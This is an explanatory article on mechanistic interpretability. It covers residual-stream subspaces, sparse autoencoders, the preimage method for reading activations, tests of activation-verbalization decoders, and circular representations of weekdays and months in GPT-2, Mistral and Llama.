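# Finding subspaces in a transformer's residual stream and labelling them from the inputs that fall nearest

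## The residual stream and what a subspace of it is

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. As it processes a text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each word or word fragment, and a single number seldom means much on its own. One way to interpret these lists is to split their space into smaller subspaces, find texts that put the model into nearly the same state within one subspace, and name what those texts share. This method goes by names such as "sparse subspace decomposition" and belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to recover the computation inside a trained network.

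### From tokens to vectors

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers and can also be seen as an arrow from the origin of a space with one dimension per number. Each vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because it is small and familiar.

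The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two additions. The attention block takes in the vectors of the current token and all earlier ones, computes how much weight each should get, and adds a weighted mix of information from them to the current token's vector. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on that one token alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds what comes out. For the vector x at one token and layer number l:

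x(mid, l) = x(l − 1) + attention output

x(l) = x(mid, l) + MLP output

Both blocks add their output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues take this picture of the architecture from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model multiplies the total by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

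GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with two blocks each, so its final vector is the starting embedding plus 24 block outputs. An early layer's contribution stays in the sum, available to every later layer, unless a later block adds its negative.

An activation is the value of such a vector at one token of one input. The activation site is the place in the model where a researcher records it. "The residual stream after layer 4" means the vector after the MLP of layer 4 has added its output. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 4 is the fifth layer.

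The structure of attention blocks gives us reason to expect information to sit in parts of this space rather than spread evenly over all of it. Each block consists of several heads that work in parallel. In GPT-2 Small, a head multiplies each 768-entry vector by a matrix that leaves only 64 numbers, mixes those across tokens, and expands the result back to 768 entries. Everything one head adds to the stream therefore lies in a region of at most 64 dimensions, and a later head likewise reads from only a small part of the stream. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, describes such regions as communication channels between layers, and one of the channels it identifies in GPT-2 has three dimensions.

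### Directions, subspaces and angles

A direction is a line through the origin, represented by an arrow of length 1. In a plane, (0.6, 0.8) is a direction. To find how far the activation (3, 4) extends along it, we multiply matching entries and add the results, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. This sum is called a dot product, and its value is the activation's coordinate along the direction.

A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. A set of mutually perpendicular directions of length 1 defines the subspace, and an activation has one coordinate for each direction. The orthogonal projection of an activation onto a subspace is the point of the subspace nearest to it. Subtracting the projection from the activation leaves a vector perpendicular to the subspace, which therefore has no component in it. If the columns of a matrix V are the chosen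 directions, an activation h has coordinates Vᵀh and projection VVᵀh.

The simplest way to make subspaces is to cut the list of entries into groups, say the first 64, the next 64 and so on. But there is little reason for a trained model to keep related information in neighbouring entries of the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues explain why with a network that applies two matrices in a row. Rotating the vectors between the matrices and building the reverse rotation into the second matrix leaves the output unchanged. Individual neurons inside an MLP are better candidates for a meaning of their own, because a non-linear function is applied to each one and a rotation would generally change the output, whereas no such function acts directly on the residual stream.

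So researchers rotate the activations before splitting their entries into groups. They multiply each activation by an orthogonal matrix R, meaning that RᵀR is the identity. This rotates the space, and may also reflect it, but preserves lengths and the angles between vectors. Multiplying by Rᵀ undoes it. Each group of entries after the rotation corresponds to a subspace that is tilted relative to the original axes.

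Activations are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

Now take two activations with four entries each:

h₁ = (3, 4, 0, 2)

h₂ = (6, 8, 1, 0)

and split the entries into two planes, the first two and the last two. In the first plane the parts are (3, 4) and (6, 8). Their lengths are 5 and 10, they point the same way, and the cosine is 1. In the second plane the parts are (0, 2) and (1, 0), with lengths 2 and 1 and a cosine of 0. If the first plane held, say, the current token and the second its position in the text, these would be two occurrences of the same word in quite different places.

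Over all four entries, the dot product is 50 and the lengths are √29 and √101, so the cosine is about 0.92. By that number alone, the two activations look nearly identical. It hides their disagreement in the second plane because each plane's cosine is weighted by the product of the two lengths in that plane, which is 50 for the first plane and 2 for the second. Even if the parts in the second plane pointed in opposite directions, the overall cosine would only fall to 0.89.

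Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, make this argument about real residual streams, and add that a part of the vector with a small length may still be the one that a particular attention head depends on. They also point out a second problem with comparing whole vectors. An input that matches on everything at once must have, for instance, the same token at the same position, so a researcher will find few such inputs, or will find texts so alike that the researcher learns nothing from them.

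### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Ferrando and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a human can interpret and that the model encodes in its activations, such as the text being in French or the previous token being "the". Much of the field assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that each feature has a direction and the coordinate along it gives the feature's strength. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, note that recent work has weakened this view, since some features need more than one dimension. A property with a cyclic order, like the day of the week, fits more naturally on a circle, which needs two dimensions.

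A space with 768 dimensions can have at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. Models seem to represent many more features than that by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show how this works and when it fails. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the coordinates along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. When two features are active at strength 1, the coordinates are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both are recovered at half strength. When all three are active at strength 1, they cancel and the activation is zero.

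Superposition causes little interference between features that seldom or never occur together. Huang and Hahn emphasize features that never occur together. If the previous token is "the", it cannot also be "under", so all the possible values of "previous token" can share a small subspace without interfering with each other.

The standard tool for pulling superposed features apart is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small separate network, trained on a large collection of activations from the model under study, and its task is to rebuild each activation out of a few directions from a large learned set (the dictionary). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form of the first half, the encoder:

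c = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here x is the activation, c is a much longer list of coefficients with one entry per dictionary direction, the two b's are learned offsets, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each coefficient by its direction and sums the results. Training reduces the gap between the rebuilt activation and the original while keeping most coefficients at zero. If most coefficients didn't have to be zero, the network could copy its input. To prevent this, some designs penalize the coefficients' total size. Others, such as the one in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), keep the k largest and zero the rest.

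Activation patching can test whether the model uses what a researcher finds with an SAE or a projection, neither of which can show this. It takes three runs. First, the researcher runs the model on a clean input and records the output. Second, they run it on a changed input, such as the same sentence with two names swapped, and save the activation at the site of interest. Third, they run the clean input again, replace the activation at that site with the saved one, and let the model finish. If the prediction moves towards what the changed input would produce, the saved activation carried something that later layers use. Subspace patching replaces only the part of the activation inside one subspace.

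### What "top-activating" can mean

Researchers usually label a direction by sorting a large set of texts by their coordinate along it and looking at the top of the list. This produces one list, because a direction gives one number per token, or two if the negative end is also meaningful. A subspace gives several numbers per token, so "top-activating" is ambiguous unless researchers specify which quantity they sorted by.

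Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structuring Sparsity*, a study of vision models, that the axes inside a learned subspace are arbitrary. Rotating them changes the activations' coordinates but not the activations or the subspace. Researchers therefore can't just pick one coordinate to rank inputs by. The two common rankings use length and angle, which rotation doesn't change.

Researchers can rank activations either by the length of their projection onto the subspace or by their similarity, within the subspace, to a query activation, which is the one they want to interpret. They call the inputs whose activations fall within a chosen distance of the query its preimage.

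Return to the first plane of the example, with (3, 4) as the query, and consider three other activations there:

| Activation in the plane | Length | Cosine with the query (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (12, −9) | 15 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1 |

Ranking by length puts (12, −9) first, while ranking by similarity puts it last and leaves the other two tied for first, although one is twenty times as long as the other.

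The two lists can lead to different labels for the same subspace, and both labels can be right. Suppose a plane held the days of the week, with an angle for each day. The longest projections would come from a mixture of Mondays, Thursdays and Sundays, so a reasonable label would be "day of the week". A search around one Tuesday would return other Tuesdays, which alone would suggest the label "Tuesday". Fel and colleagues interpret their subspaces at both levels, using a projection's length to measure how strongly a concept is present and its position inside the subspace to identify which variety. Huang and Hahn find the general label by repeating the search for many queries in the same subspace and looking for what the results have in common.

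Ranking by length groups together activations that point in unrelated directions. Cosine similarity doesn't account for strength, so an activation with a tiny component in the subspace can rank as high as one with a large component.

### Two designs: partition and block-sparse dictionary

Papers that decompose activations into subspaces build two rather different objects, and the word "sparse" properly fits only one of them.

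A partition divides the space into mutually perpendicular subspaces that together fill it. Huang and Hahn define one as a rotation R plus a list of subspace sizes that add up to the number of dimensions, which is 768 for GPT-2 Small. Their smallest subspaces have 32 dimensions, so there can be at most 24 subspaces. At every token, the activation has a part in each subspace, and the parts add up exactly to the original activation. Huang and Hahn compare the subspaces to variables in a program, each of which always holds some value. That suits properties every token has, such as its position or the token before it. Superposition can still occur, but only inside a subspace, between the possible values of one variable.

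In a block-sparse dictionary the subspaces, or blocks, are small and numerous, and only a few of them take part in rebuilding any one activation:

x = Σ z_g D_g + error, summed over the few active blocks g

D_g holds the directions that span block g, and z_g holds the activation's coordinates in that block. In the common version, the network computes coordinates for every block, keeps the k blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest, and sets the others to zero. Jerpelea and Ananthram describe the resulting representation as sparse across concepts and dense within each one. If every block has one dimension, the network reduces to an SAE.

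Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, train such a dictionary on GPT-2 Small with 4,096 blocks of six dimensions, of which 20 are active at each token. These blocks contain 24,576 directions in a 768-dimensional space, so they cannot all be perpendicular to one another, and superposition occurs between blocks as well as within them. The 20 active blocks supply only 120 coordinates, too few to rebuild an arbitrary 768-entry vector, so the formula has an error term, which a partition doesn't need. But the dictionary has room for properties that most tokens lack. A block for weekday names can stay at zero throughout text about something else, whereas a subspace in a partition has to hold some value even there.

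## Reading an activation from the inputs that produce it

A researcher can search for near neighbours of a whole activation or of its part in one subspace. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) developed the preimage method for whole activations in *InversionView*, and two of them, Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn, later extended it to subspaces.

This method assumes that the information in an activation is whatever the inputs that produce it (its preimage) have in common. Suppose an activation stays the same when "John is on leave today" becomes "John has a cute dog", but changes whenever the sentence is about somebody else. Then a later layer can learn from it only that the subject is John. To read the activation, a researcher collects inputs from its preimage and looks for what they share. Anything that varies freely among them is not in the activation. The usual alternative is a probe, a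 small classifier that predicts one chosen property from activations, so the researcher must guess the property beforehand.

### The threshold

In a real network, different inputs rarely produce exactly the same activation. The definition therefore allows some slack:

B(z, ε) = { x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

Here z is the query activation, x is any valid input, f(x) is the activation that x produces at the same site, D is a measure of distance and ε is the threshold. An input belongs to the preimage if its activation at any one of its tokens is within ε of z. Another reason for the threshold is that later layers can read a large change in an activation more easily than a tiny one, so a property that barely changes the activation counts as absent.

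The researcher chooses both D and ε. Huang and colleagues first look at inputs sorted by distance, form an idea of what the activation holds, and then set the threshold where it best summarizes that idea. This is somewhat circular, but they argue that a different threshold changes how detailed the reading is but not its subject. In their example, a model that adds three-digit numbers is processing 550 + 737. The inputs nearest to the activation all have 5 and 7 as their hundreds digits, in that order. The same digits appear in reverse order at a distance of 0.009, pairs of 5 and 6 at 0.073, and pairs of 5 and 8 at 0.102. These readings are compatible. However, the threshold they use for this model is 0.1, so a label based strictly on it would include pairs of 5 and 6 and exclude pairs of 5 and 8, which is oddly specific.

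Taking a fixed number of nearest neighbours instead would be worse, because they can share a real pattern that the model does not use. In the same model, the inputs nearest to one activation at the plus sign all shared the first two digits of the first number, which suggests that the activation stores them. But when Huang and colleagues replaced the activation with its average over the test set, the model's predictions hardly changed. A threshold of 0.1 does not single out those digits, because no two inputs produce activations at that site more than 0.0184 apart, so the preimage contains every possible input.

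### Generating inputs with a decoder

The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, so most tasks have too many to check. Huang and colleagues instead train a second network, the decoder, to propose likely members of the preimage. They run the original model on many inputs and save each activation with its site and the input that produced it. The decoder, a two-layer transformer in most of their experiments, learns to generate the input from the activation and the site. For the addition model, they used 100 million training examples.

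To read a query activation, the researchers feed it to the decoder and sample candidate inputs. Because the decoder is trained to recover the exact input, the candidates tend to be too similar to the original. The researchers counter this by adding random noise to the activation and raising the sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens come up more often. They then run each candidate through the original model, measure the distance between its activation at each token and the query activation, and take the smallest distance. Candidates within ε go on one list and the rest on another. The rejected inputs are useful too, because they show which changes move the activation.

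Running each sample through the original model ensures that every sample on the first list belongs to the preimage, because any nonsense the decoder generates will have a large distance and be excluded. But the list may not represent the whole preimage. If the decoder never generated some group of inputs that belong there, the remaining samples would look too much alike, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the activation holds information it doesn't.

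Huang and colleagues could check this directly for addition because there are only 810,000 possible problems. For eight random query activations, they computed every problem's distance from the query and the probability that the decoder would generate it. No problem inside the preimage had a disproportionately low probability, although some near the edge were unlikely to appear until the researchers added noise or raised the temperature. For the other tasks, they used a weaker check that covers only the exceptions somebody thinks of. They wrote inputs that violated their proposed interpretation and measured the distances, and all of them fell outside the preimage.

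### Counting letters

The simplest case is a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer, which Huang and colleagues trained to count letters. A typical input is "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", and the right continuation is 8, because v occurs eight times before the bar. Each string contains three different letters, each occurring one to nine times. The model reaches 99.53% accuracy on strings that were not in its training data. The distance between an input's activation and the query activation is the length of their difference divided by the length of the query activation. With ε at 0.1, an input is in the preimage if this distance is at most 0.1.

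At the letter after the bar, the head in layer 0 attends to the earlier occurrences of the same letter, which suggests that the counting happens there. Huang and colleagues compared the residual stream at this token before and after the MLP of layer 0, using a query string with three g's. Before the MLP, the letter to be counted was g in every sample, so the activation clearly held the letter. The count was less precise, since two strings with four g's lay closer to the query than one of the strings with three. After the MLP, only strings with three g's remained inside the preimage. In another of their examples, with seven a's, the distance to the nearest sample with eight rose from about 0.065 before the MLP to 0.158 after it. The count was already in the activation before the MLP, which moved neighbouring counts further apart so that a later layer could distinguish them.

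In layer 1, the head copies information from the target letter to the colon, where the model predicts the number. Samples from the preimage of this head's output still had a count of three, but the counted letter could be c, m or another letter. The output had kept the count and lost most of the information about the letter, which the model no longer needed. Some of that information remained, because for a query with five m's, the counted letter was m or t in every sample up to a distance of about 0.035. Other letters appeared only beyond that, still well within 0.1.

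All of this is a hypothesis about the model until someone intervenes on it. Huang and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of strings that differ in one character before the bar and so have different correct counts. They replaced the attention outputs one after another with those from the partner string. Replacing the target letter's output in layer 0 accounted for the entire effect on the prediction, and then replacing the colon's output in layer 1 added almost nothing. When they worked backwards from the last layer, the colon's output accounted for the entire effect and the target letter's output added nothing. We would expect this pattern if the exact count travels along a single path.

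The result depended partly on the choice of pairs. When Huang and colleagues drew the partner strings at random, so that their lengths could differ, information about each token's position also affected the prediction. Longer strings tend to contain more of any given letter, and the model uses length as a rough clue alongside its exact count. Patching can reveal a path only for information that differs between the two inputs, so the one-character pairs, which always had the same length, could not reveal the use of this clue. The preimages did contain it, since samples at the colon roughly matched the query in length.

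In this example, Huang and colleagues suppose that the head in layer 1 reads a subspace where the model stores the count. They suggest that one could find this subspace by adjusting a projection until the inputs in the preimage share only the count.

### Names in GPT-2 Small

For a model trained on ordinary text, they used GPT-2 Small, with sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had already found 26 attention heads that take part in this task, using experiments tailored to it. They call head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9) a name mover because it copies the recipient's name to the last token. InversionView led to the same interpretation. For one query, every sample in the preimage had Justin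 as the recipient, while the rest of the sentence varied. Across all 26 heads, the preimages led to a different interpretation in only three cases.

Head 5.9, one of the three, had samples with almost nothing in common, which would normally mean that the head carries almost no information. However, Huang and colleagues had trained the decoder only on sentences of this one pattern. If the head signals that a sentence has the pattern, comparing the samples cannot reveal this, because every candidate has it. How we read an activation thus depends on the range of inputs we consider, as well as on the distance and the threshold.

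The choice of distance measure affected which threshold worked. Huang and colleagues used cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, again with a threshold of 0.1. When they tried the length-based distance from the counting task on the same activation of head 9.9, no sample fell within 0.1, but they recovered the earlier reading at 0.4. They attributed the need for a larger threshold to the number of dimensions, 768 in GPT-2 Small against 64 in the counting model, because in a larger space only extremely similar vectors come so close by that measure. A threshold that suits one model or distance measure is therefore a poor guide to what would suit another.

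### The addition circuit

The three-digit addition model has two layers with four heads each and solves 98.01% of test problems. It writes the answer from left to right, so at the equals sign it has to produce the leading digit before any of the others. Huang and colleagues read the activations at that point. In layer 0, three heads bring in the hundreds digits of the two numbers, and the fourth brings in the tens digits, which determine whether there is a carry. Layer 1 mostly passes this information on. The researchers found no path that reliably brings in the ones digits.

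If that reading is right, the model should have trouble only when the tens digits add up to exactly 9, because a carry from the ones digits then changes the hundreds digit. For example, 362 + 437 is 799, but 362 + 438 is 800. All of the model's errors were on problems of this kind. They make up a tenth of all problems, and the model solves 80.06% of those in the test set, which accounts for its entire overall error rate of about 2%. Guessing would get only half of them right. The model may do better because the preimages of two heads in layer 1 occasionally contain some vague information about the ones digits. This is perhaps the study's best evidence for the method, since the reading explains where the model fails as well as how it succeeds.

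Patching supported the account for the other digits too. Across all these experiments, the largest effect from any head outside the proposed paths was 5.92% of the total.

The preimages also showed that a head's output can carry information about a digit it barely attends to, which is not visible from the attention weights alone. On one input, the fourth head attended almost entirely to a single tens digit, an 8, but every sample from the preimage had a second tens digit of at least 4, enough to cause a carry. When Huang and colleagues wrote inputs with a smaller second digit, the activations were far from the query activation and the attention pattern was different. The output carried information about the second digit because a smaller one would have drawn the head's attention elsewhere.

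In another test, a language model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote the labels from up to 20 samples of each preimage. Its summaries captured the main content in almost all cases. But it would write "always" even when the samples included a counterexample, and the same prompt sometimes led to different conclusions on minor points.

### Factual recall in a larger model

The largest model in the study is GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues call their results on it preliminary. They examined 25 attention heads in the upper half of the model as it completed statements such as "LGA 775 is created by" (the answer is Intel). The decoder for this task has to generate many different subjects that share an attribute, so they built it from a pretrained model, GPT-2 Medium.

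Some heads carried only the relation, such as "developed by". Others carried an attribute of the subject, such as being Czech, but often not the attribute the prompt asked for. For example, one head's output contained "soccer" for an athlete, and did so just as well when the sentence was about the language he speaks.

Another activation seemed to mean "related to Canada". Its preimage included York University, which is in Toronto, and excluded the University of York, which is in England. It also included "U of York", which reflected a mistake by the model itself. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "U of York is located in", its twelve most likely next tokens included "Toronto" and "Canada".

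The method was also less reliable at this size. The decoder often produced too few varied samples within 0.1, so Huang and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.25. The preimage may be thin because few inputs lie near the query or because the decoder can't find them. They could tell which by trying every input in the addition task, but that isn't possible with English sentences.

### Asking a language model to describe the activation

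Lists of inputs take a while to read. An alternative is activation verbalization, in which a second language model receives the activation and answers questions about it in plain words. One method, Patchscopes, inserts the activation into a prompt for a copy of the original model, with no further training. Another trains the second model on activations paired with questions and answers, a task called LatentQA. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that such a model may implicitly reconstruct the original input and infer its explanation from that.

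The second model has knowledge of its own, which makes its answers hard to interpret. For example, a decoder might be given an activation from a text about the United States and asked which currency the country uses. If it answers "dollar", it may have read the currency from the activation, or it may have read only "United States" and supplied the currency itself. In the second case, the researcher has learned nothing about the original model beyond the text they gave it.

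*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Ministral. Its first tests used six sets of questions from earlier studies, about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a control, the same questions went to a model that saw the text but no activations. On Llama, the control averaged 0.64, the same as the decoder trained on LatentQA, while Patchscopes scored 0.38. On Ministral, the control scored 0.68, the trained decoder 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. A good score on these questions therefore cannot show that a method has read anything from the activations beyond what is in the input text.

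They then checked whether the activations contain enough of the input for that explanation to work. They trained a network that reconstructed the text almost word for word from the Llama activations of all its tokens. An ordinary model that answered from the reconstructed text matched or beat the trained decoder on four of the six sets and did worse on the two about athletes.

These results show that a decoder could get by on the input alone. To find out where its answers come from, Li and colleagues invented people with a country of origin, a favourite food and other attributes, and fine-tuned the original model to know them. In one version, the attributes fit the stereotypes that go with each name. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, both names and attributes were made up. Here is the accuracy on country of origin:

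| Version | Text only, no activations | Patchscopes | Decoder trained on LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Names and attributes made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained decoder did well only when a country could be inferred from a name. On the made-up version, both methods scored zero for all six attributes. With activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, the decoders' answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, which is fairly direct evidence that the decoders relied on the names.

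Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement by training the decoder on facts about made-up people that were absent from the original model. A faithful decoder should score zero on this test. The trained decoder scored between 0.12 and 0.45 depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. I would discount the exact figures, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes got credit if any of its 32 outputs contained the answer.

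Li and colleagues confirmed that the original model could answer questions about the made-up people, but this doesn't establish that the activations they took contained the facts. In a larger version of the made-up set, a probe trained directly on the activations reached only 0.18 to 0.38, so the zeros may have occurred because the facts were hard for any method to find there.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report contrary evidence in *Activation Oracles*. They trained decoders on about a million examples from a more varied set of tasks, then applied them to models with a secret. In one game, a model gives hints about a word such as "moon" without saying it, and the word appears nowhere in the prompt. The decoder named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method in the comparison. On a task where the model follows a hidden instruction, the decoder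 scored 59%, against 52% for the best earlier method. The word game is stronger evidence because the hidden instruction is in the prompt, in an encoded form that a decoder might recover and translate. Trained decoders can therefore sometimes report something that the input doesn't contain.

Training sometimes includes recovering the input. One procedure in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) first trains an adapter to reconstruct the source text, then trains the system to answer questions.

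Huang and colleagues' decoder also adds its own knowledge, most clearly in the factual-recall task, where it has to know which names are Czech. But because it writes inputs, researchers can run them through the original model and detect a wrong guess by the large distance between the resulting activation and the query activation. A sentence like "this is about Czechia" has no such distance, so researchers have to test it another way. Huang and Hahn's later work on subspaces searches a database of stored activations from real text instead of using a decoder, which limits the preimage to texts in that database.

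## Circles for weekdays and months found by clustering sparse features

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find subspaces. They grouped SAE directions that point roughly the same way and examined each group as a whole. A few groups contained a circle, with the days of the week or the months of the year around it in calendar order. These circles have become the usual example of features that need more than one direction to represent.

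### When a feature needs more than one dimension

Any two directions span a plane, so an interpretable plane might just contain two unrelated features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that are either independent or a mixture.

Two parts a and b are independent if p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The paper's example is the latitude and longitude of a place. Both are present whenever the text names a place, but two separate one-dimensional features would describe them just as well.

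In a mixture, b stays at zero for some share of the inputs while only a varies, and the rest of the inputs lie elsewhere. The paper's example is dog breeds, with one direction per breed. No dog has two breeds in this scheme, so only one direction is in use at a time, and each direction can count as a separate feature.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it either of these. Points spread evenly around a circle form an irreducible feature, because however we rotate the axes, a point's horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for its vertical coordinate, and no straight line contains more than two of the points.

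Real activations are noisy and never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores for a cloud of points in a plane. The separability index uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells us about another and is zero if they are independent:

S = minimum over rotations of Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

They try 1,000 angles, estimate the probabilities at each angle by sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid, and keep the smallest result. A low value means that the parts are separable, despite the name.

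The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that falls within a narrow band. For a direction v and a shift c, a point f is in the band if |v·f + c| is less than ε times the root mean square of v·f + c over all points. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and search for the v and c that capture the most points. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

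If the weekdays were seven exact, equally common points at the corners of a heptagon, this definition, read literally, would count them as a mixture, because a line through two corners would contain two sevenths of the data. Engels and colleagues don't require a feature to be continuous, but they note that points between the days would lower the mixture index. A similar problem arises for Huang and Hahn, who liken their groups of mutually exclusive features to these irreducible features. A group with one direction per value looks more like the dog breeds, which Engels and colleagues count as reducible.

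### From a dictionary of directions to a circle

An SAE can rebuild points spread around a circle from two directions that span the plane, but most points then need both, and training penalizes every active direction. The penalty is lower if the SAE learns many directions around the circle and rebuilds each point from the few nearest to it. Dalili and Mahdavi later proved a version of this for features of any dimension. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity, so a clustering algorithm can group them. Engels and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, and the clusters matched the planes.

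For GPT-2 Small, they took the roughly 25,000 directions of an existing SAE for layer 7 and divided them into 1,000 clusters based on the angles between them. They also trained SAEs with 65,536 directions each on layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B. That was too many directions for the same algorithm, so they linked each direction to the two most similar to it, removed every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each group of directions that remained connected as a cluster. Layer 8 produced about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 directions.

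For each cluster, they then ran the SAE on a large set of activations, set the coefficients of all directions outside the cluster to zero, and added up the rest, skipping any token at which nothing in the cluster was active. The sum is the part of each activation that the cluster accounts for. To plot these parts, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the points vary along them, and they coloured each point by its token. The colours can be used to label regions of the plot, just as a list of top examples can be used to label a single direction. If every point in one region comes from "Tuesday", that is the region's label.

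Clustering sparse features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small revealed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle or an arc. Clustering features from layer 8 of Mistral revealed days and months. The circle was usually in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the cluster was active. The circle's radius changed with that strength, so the whole cloud of points was closer to a cone.

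Mistral's circles also contained tokens that are not names of days or months. "Weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. These placements suggest broader labels, something like "position in the week" and "position in the year".

The researchers found the circles by eye, then used the two scores to test whether a computer could have found them. They multiplied the separability index by one minus the mixture index, averaging over several planes per cluster. Among the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. When the scores were combined another way, months dropped to 105th while the other two barely moved. The scores can shorten the list of plots that a person still has to inspect.

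### Moving a day around the circle

A circle in a plot may not affect what the model does, so Engels and colleagues looked for a task that might depend on it. They used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with every day and every number from one to seven, and similar prompts for months with numbers up to twelve.

| Model | Weekdays, correct of 49 | Months, correct of 144 |
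|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 weekday prompts and 12 month prompts right, so GPT-2 cannot do either task, although it has the circles. Mistral failed on all seven prompts that asked for the day seven days later, and most of its wrong answers on both tasks were one day or one month too early.

For the intervention, they reduced the activations at the starting day's token to their first five principal components. They then fitted a linear map, the circular probe, that places the days in order around a circle, 360/7 degrees apart. To change Monday to Friday, they moved the activation to Friday's point on the circle rather than substituting an activation from a Friday prompt. They also replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts, in case the model also stored the day elsewhere.

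In the early layers of both Llama and Mistral, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a Friday prompt. It usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest unchanged. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt and no longer uses it at the original token.

This circle came from a probe fitted using the day labels, so Engels and colleagues repeated the test in Mistral with the plane they had found by clustering, which matters more for the method. They measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative number means the new answer scored higher. At layer 8, the average was −2.58 with the ordinary probe and −2.01 with the clustered plane. When they applied both layer 8 probes at layer 6, the ordinary one stopped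 working (0.029), but the clustered plane still gave −2.32. Apparently, the ordinary probe had fitted details specific to layer 8, while the SAE, trained on a wide range of text, had found a plane that neighbouring layers share.

They also tried positions off the circle, from its center out to twice its radius. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as we would expect if the angle represents the day.

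These experiments show that two coordinates at the day's token are enough to determine which day the model starts from. They don't show that the model normally relies on those two coordinates alone, because the averaging removed any other copies of the day. They also don't show how the model adds two days to Monday.

### Where the addition happens

The model may add two days to Monday by rotating Monday's point two sevenths of a turn. Researchers had found small transformers that do modular addition with circles, and Engels and colleagues found a hint that Mistral does this too. They took the layer 25 activations at the last token, subtracted what the starting day and the number each explained separately, and found that the answers formed a clear circle in what remained.

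In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a different mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

To find where the model combines the starting month and the number, the researchers trained a search for subspaces at the last token whose contents they could copy between prompts to change the answer predictably. Just before the MLP of layer 18, copying the starting month or the number worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, so the MLP had already combined the two. They could recover a circle at the starting month's token in nearly every layer, but found no reliable circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had computed the answer.

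The most convincing test copied the result of one kind of problem into another. A prompt about months produced "February" when given the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=". In the opposite direction, an addition prompt given the activation from "six months after August" produced 14, or occasionally 114. Over 60% of such swaps gave the expected sum, counting those off by exactly 100. Prompts that reach March through 3 produced different numbers from those that reach it through 15, a difference that a rotation around a twelve-month circle would have erased.

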